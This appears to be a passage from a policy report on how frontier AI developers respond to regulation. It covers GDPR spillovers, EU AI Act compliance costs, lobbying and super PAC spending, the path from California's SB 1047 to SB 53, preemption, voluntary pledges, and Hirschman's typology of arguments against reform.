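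The GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, led some companies to extend its protections beyond Europe and others to limit its reach. Microsoft gave its customers worldwide the law's main rights. Reuters reported that Facebook changed its terms so that 1.5 billion users outside Europe no longer had a contract with its Irish subsidiary and therefore lost the law's protection. Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and found that they substantially cut their links to outside technology companies, even when the GDPR didn't bind them.

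Other studies measured what the law cost:

- Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and that the launch of new ones fell by half.
- Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect, but the number had recovered by the end of 2018.
- Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones.

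More than 1,000 American news sites blocked European readers in the first months after the GDPR took effect, according to a count Nieman Lab reported. Most of the businesses that left the European market were small or had few customers there. Frontier developers are large and have many European customers, which is one reason to expect most of them to stay.

Bradford's last condition applies differently to two types of AI rule. Because training is expensive, a developer trains one model for the whole world, so a rule about training or safety tests either affects every user or makes the developer withhold the model from that market. Rules about features tend to divide the market because a feature is easy to switch off in one country, as Apple and Meta have shown.

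Governments may also copy one another's laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on making developers publish safety frameworks, which is the core of the three state laws. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published such frameworks before any of those laws existed. Much of what looks like compliance is therefore what developers were already doing, which probably also explains why none of them left California. Influence can run the other way too, and the law firm Lewis Silkin expects a "Washington effect" to endure in British AI policy (*AI report card update!*, 2026).

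### What the impact assessments left out

The Commission has studied such reactions before. In 2021, when it proposed a carbon charge on certain imports, it used an economic model to estimate how much production and pollution would move abroad.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act concentrated on compliance costs. For a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, it estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it, or about 5% to 9% of the system's cost in total. It didn't estimate how many products companies would delay or withhold. It also didn't assess the rules for general-purpose models, because the EU's governments and Parliament added those during later negotiations. In the American states, the official analyses that accompany bills deal mostly with what the state itself will have to spend.

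GovAI's figures could serve as a baseline because they end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The UK has similar data protection law but no AI Act, so if releases in the EU fell further behind those in the UK after August 2026, the AI Act would be a likely cause. Before then, however, the gap was about four releases in every hundred, and the four companies make perhaps a hundred releases a year. A rise from four late releases a year to eight could easily be chance, so an assessor would also have to ask the companies what date they had first planned for each release.

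## Lobbying by AI developers over regulation

A company that relocates or withholds a product leaves the law unchanged. It can also try to change the law by persuading legislators to weaken, delay, replace or drop a bill.

For the planner, the offset ratio then applies only to whatever rule survives:

expected effect = chance that the rule passes × effect of the rule as passed × (1 − offset ratio)

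Suppose a strict bill would remove 100 units of risk, has a 20% chance of passing and would have an offset ratio of 30%. Its expected effect is 14 units. Amendments would cut the direct effect to 40 units, but raise the chance of passing to 70% and lower the offset ratio to 10%, since companies would have less to avoid. The expected effect would rise to about 25 units. But if the strict bill had a 50% chance of passing, its expected effect was 35 units and the bill's author should have refused the amendments. Opponents therefore gain a lot by convincing an author that a strict bill can't pass.

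### Direct lobbying

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report each quarter what they spend. These are the figures for 2026, in millions of dollars.

| Company | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| Anthropic | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 1.20 | 1.53 |

The spring figures come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). The summer figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) for Meta and from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) for the other companies. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the summer total for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. The summer figures above for those three companies add up to only $5.8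 million, a gap Infobae attributes to Nvidia's different accounting method.

Some of that increase is a reaction to proposed rules. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also growing fast and preparing to go public, so they would probably have spent more on lobbying anyway.

The filings leave out lobbying in state capitals, where the American laws on frontier developers have passed. They also list the topics a company lobbied on but not what it wanted. Some of the lobbying may help a regulator. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for companies that share information. Rivals might need that protection if they ever agreed to slow down together.

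### Campaign groups

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs channel AI money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money goes to elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

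NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results of the November 2026 elections:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own count) |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker, which counts only $79 million in spending by AI super PACs, all of it on House and Senate seats. The success rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it.

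Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. When Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress, Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After the race, pushback from OpenAI's employees led Brockman to cancel a planned $25 million donation.

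### Help with drafting

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Early versions would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly safety certificates.

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly committee handling SB 1047 that it would support the bill if legislators changed it, and enclosed a detailed list of proposed changes. Political scientists call this a "legislative subsidy" because it supplies expertise and drafting work that a small legislative office can't easily produce. Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, describes the changes.

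| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but moved its main tasks to an existing agency |
| Punish companies before any harm only for dishonesty, missing safety plans or imminent danger | Limited civil penalties to actual harm or imminent danger, but kept court orders |
| Judge "reasonable care" partly by the quality of a company's safety plan | Did so |
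| Drop criminal penalties and the pricing rules for computing | Dropped both |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents, instead of 72 hours | Kept 72 hours |

Calvin says start-ups and larger companies had also objected to the pricing rules, and that several groups worried about the cost of a new agency. The table therefore shows which of Anthropic's requests succeeded, but not whose lobbying caused the changes.

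On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the benefits of the bill now "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Wiener's amendments had weakened the bill but won over few of the other critics. OpenAI (2024) wrote to oppose the bill the same day, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still objected, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto.

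### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting (Newsom, 2024). He then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill.

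The group's June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on its advice, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes, with a duty to take reasonable care | Yes, but the developer decides what is in it |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
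| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest penalty for a first offence | 10% of the cost of the training compute | $1 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The final law does not require outside audits, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed yearly ones from 2030. Business groups were still lobbying at that point, with the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposing SB 53 and the state's Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations seeking further changes.

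SB 53 contains most of what Anthropic requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents. It omits what Anthropic called the core of its proposal, which would have made developers share liability for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan contributed to it. The industry thus ended up with a lighter rule than the most supportive large developer had suggested.

It is unclear how much lobbying influenced Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He had his own interests, including the state's tax revenue and his national ambitions, and might have vetoed the bill without any lobbying. But his stated reason can't be the whole explanation, because he criticised SB 1047 for covering only the biggest models, then signed a law that also covers only the biggest models and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

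### Rules that hurt rivals more

A company may support a rule because its rivals would find it harder to follow, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. If a rule required a safety plan that costs $20 million a year, a developer that already spends $15 million on one would pay $5 million more, while a rival without one would pay the full $20 million.

Anthropic was in the first position because it already had a safety policy, and it told Newsom that the burden of SB 1047 was feasible "for companies like ours". The bill largely exempted small companies, which weakens the common criticism that such support is an attempt to shut out start-ups. The extra costs would have fallen mainly on large developers without a serious safety plan. That was partly the bill's purpose, so Anthropic's self-interest isn't a reason to reject it. A planner has more reason to worry when a supporter asks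 for requirements that add costs for others without reducing risk, such as a certificate that only one company's method can earn.

### National rules in place of state ones

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not, and Leading the Future wants a ceiling. A developer that dislikes state rules gains more from one win in Congress than from many separate fights in state capitals.

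In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 the president issued an order discouraging such laws, though it could not repeal them.

OpenAI has asked for federal rules instead of state ones since at least its 2024 letter. On 9 September 2026 it went further and called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This could be better than state law, because it would bind every American developer, including one with no customers in California. It could also be a way to remove state laws while Congress argues over a replacement. The order of events distinguishes these cases, because there is no gap if the federal duties take effect before the state ones lapse, but developers have little reason to help pass those duties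 if preemption comes first.

### Delays and pledges

A delay is easier to obtain than a repeal because lobbyists don't have to argue that the rule is wrong. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked the EU for a two-year pause in parts of its AI Act. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The first of these duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

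The companies got most of the delay they wanted, but the EU might have had to delay anyway because the technical standards that explain how to comply were running late. The rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to frontier developers, took effect on schedule.

A voluntary pledge can serve the same purpose as a delay by making a law seem unnecessary. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called these promises "morally binding", Infobae reports. The accord includes the audits that California left out of SB 53, but no court can enforce it.

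Evidence from the chemical industry suggests that voluntary promises achieve little without penalties. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme after a leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. King and Lenox (2000) found that its members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and perhaps more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside checks or sanctions. A legislator who is offered a pledge by AI developers could ask who will audit it, when the first report is due and what the penalty is for missing that date, then write the same terms into a bill that takes effect if the developers break the pledge.

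### How far lobbying moves policy

Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington for four years. On most of them policy didn't change, and the side with more money won only slightly more often, partly because well-funded groups often lined up on both sides, as they have over AI. Defending the status quo was a bigger advantage than having more money. A federal AI law has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a veto, so opponents can block it at any of these steps.

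Kang (2016) estimated that lobbying on energy bills in Congress changed a bill's chance of passing very little, yet earned companies an average return of over 130%. For a developer facing a rule that would cost it $500 million, spending $8 million a year on lobbying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that rule by at least 1.6 percentage points. Low spending therefore doesn't show that a company cares little about a rule.

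Meng and Rode (2019) found that lobbying had a larger effect on the American climate bill of 2009–10, which failed in the Senate. They used share prices to estimate which companies would gain or lose from the bill, and concluded that lobbying had cut its chance of passing by 13 percentage points. Companies that expected losses lobbied more effectively than those that expected gains.

These estimates all have the same weakness. Companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened, so heavy spending may coincide with strict laws even if the lobbying weakens them. Researchers can correct for this only by making assumptions about what would have happened without the lobbying.

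Donations can also improve access to officials. In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its supporters. Senior officials attended more than three times as often when the group revealed that the supporters were donors. The experiment did not measure votes.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that businesses have the most influence on subjects that voters ignore. Voters no longer ignore AI. NDTV Profit cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor and then supported state AI rules. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to closely contested general elections, which suggests that the groups had learned to keep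 a lower profile.

### Forecasts as bargaining moves

Lobbyists often predict how others will react to a rule. Two of the most common predictions about AI rules are that China will win and that companies will leave. OpenAI used both against California's SB 1047, warning that engineers would leave the state and arguing that only federal rules would keep the US ahead of China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*.

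Such forecasts cost almost nothing to make, and the person making them gains if a legislator believes them, so they are bargaining moves. They may still be true. The economist Albert Hirschman gave a useful way of sorting them in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of two centuries of arguments against reform. He found three that kept returning:

- Perversity: the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. In the terms used here, the offset ratio is above 100%.
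- Futility: the reform won't change anything. The offset ratio is about 100%, or the direct effect was close to zero from the start.
- Jeopardy: the reform may work, but it endangers something else of value. The offset ratio can't show this, because the loss is to a different goal.

All three arguments appeared in the fight over SB 1047. Newsom's worry that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security" is a perversity argument, since people who feel safe take fewer precautions. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued futility when it claimed that the bill would miss its goals, and jeopardy when it said that the bill would weaken American leadership. After the veto, CalChamber (2024), the state's business lobby, said that the bill had put California's position as an innovation hub at "tremendous risk".

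The perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile, because a rule that developers can ignore is unlikely to do much damage. An opponent who makes both should have to choose one, or say which developers would ignore the rule and which would be harmed by it.

To test a claim that a law would backfire (perversity), a planner needs the steps from the law to the harm spelled out as explicitly as the steps in the plan itself. For SB 1047, that means identifying who would take fewer precautions because of the law, and which precautions they would drop. A claim that the law would have no effect (futility) can be tested by counting the dangerous models it would miss. If half of the models found to have dangerous abilities fall below the law's threshold, the critics are right about the threshold, and the remedy is to change it. Newsom's veto message included no such count.

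Developers who claim that a rule would jeopardize the American lead in AI need to specify how much of the lead would be lost and when. Suppose the lead over Chinese developers is six months, the low end of Amodei's estimate, and a rule delays every release by two weeks while training continues. The delay wouldn't accumulate from one model to the next, so the loss would be real but most of the lead would remain. A one-year ban on training could eliminate the whole lead.

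It also helps to check whether the speaker's preferred alternative would have the same problem. A federal rule would slow American developers in competing with China just as much as an identical state rule, so competition with China is a reason to prefer federal law only if differing state rules would add costs of their own. A company that threatens to leave should say whether it means its headquarters or its sales, and by when. The companies that made earlier threats over California's AI bills specified neither.

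Hirschman applied the same suspicion to reformers, who tend to claim that disaster is imminent unless their proposal passes. Anthropic's August 2024 letter to Newsom is a moderate example, warning of serious misuse of AI in biology or hacking, perhaps in as little as one to three years. Readers can compare that forecast with events in August 2027, when the three years end.
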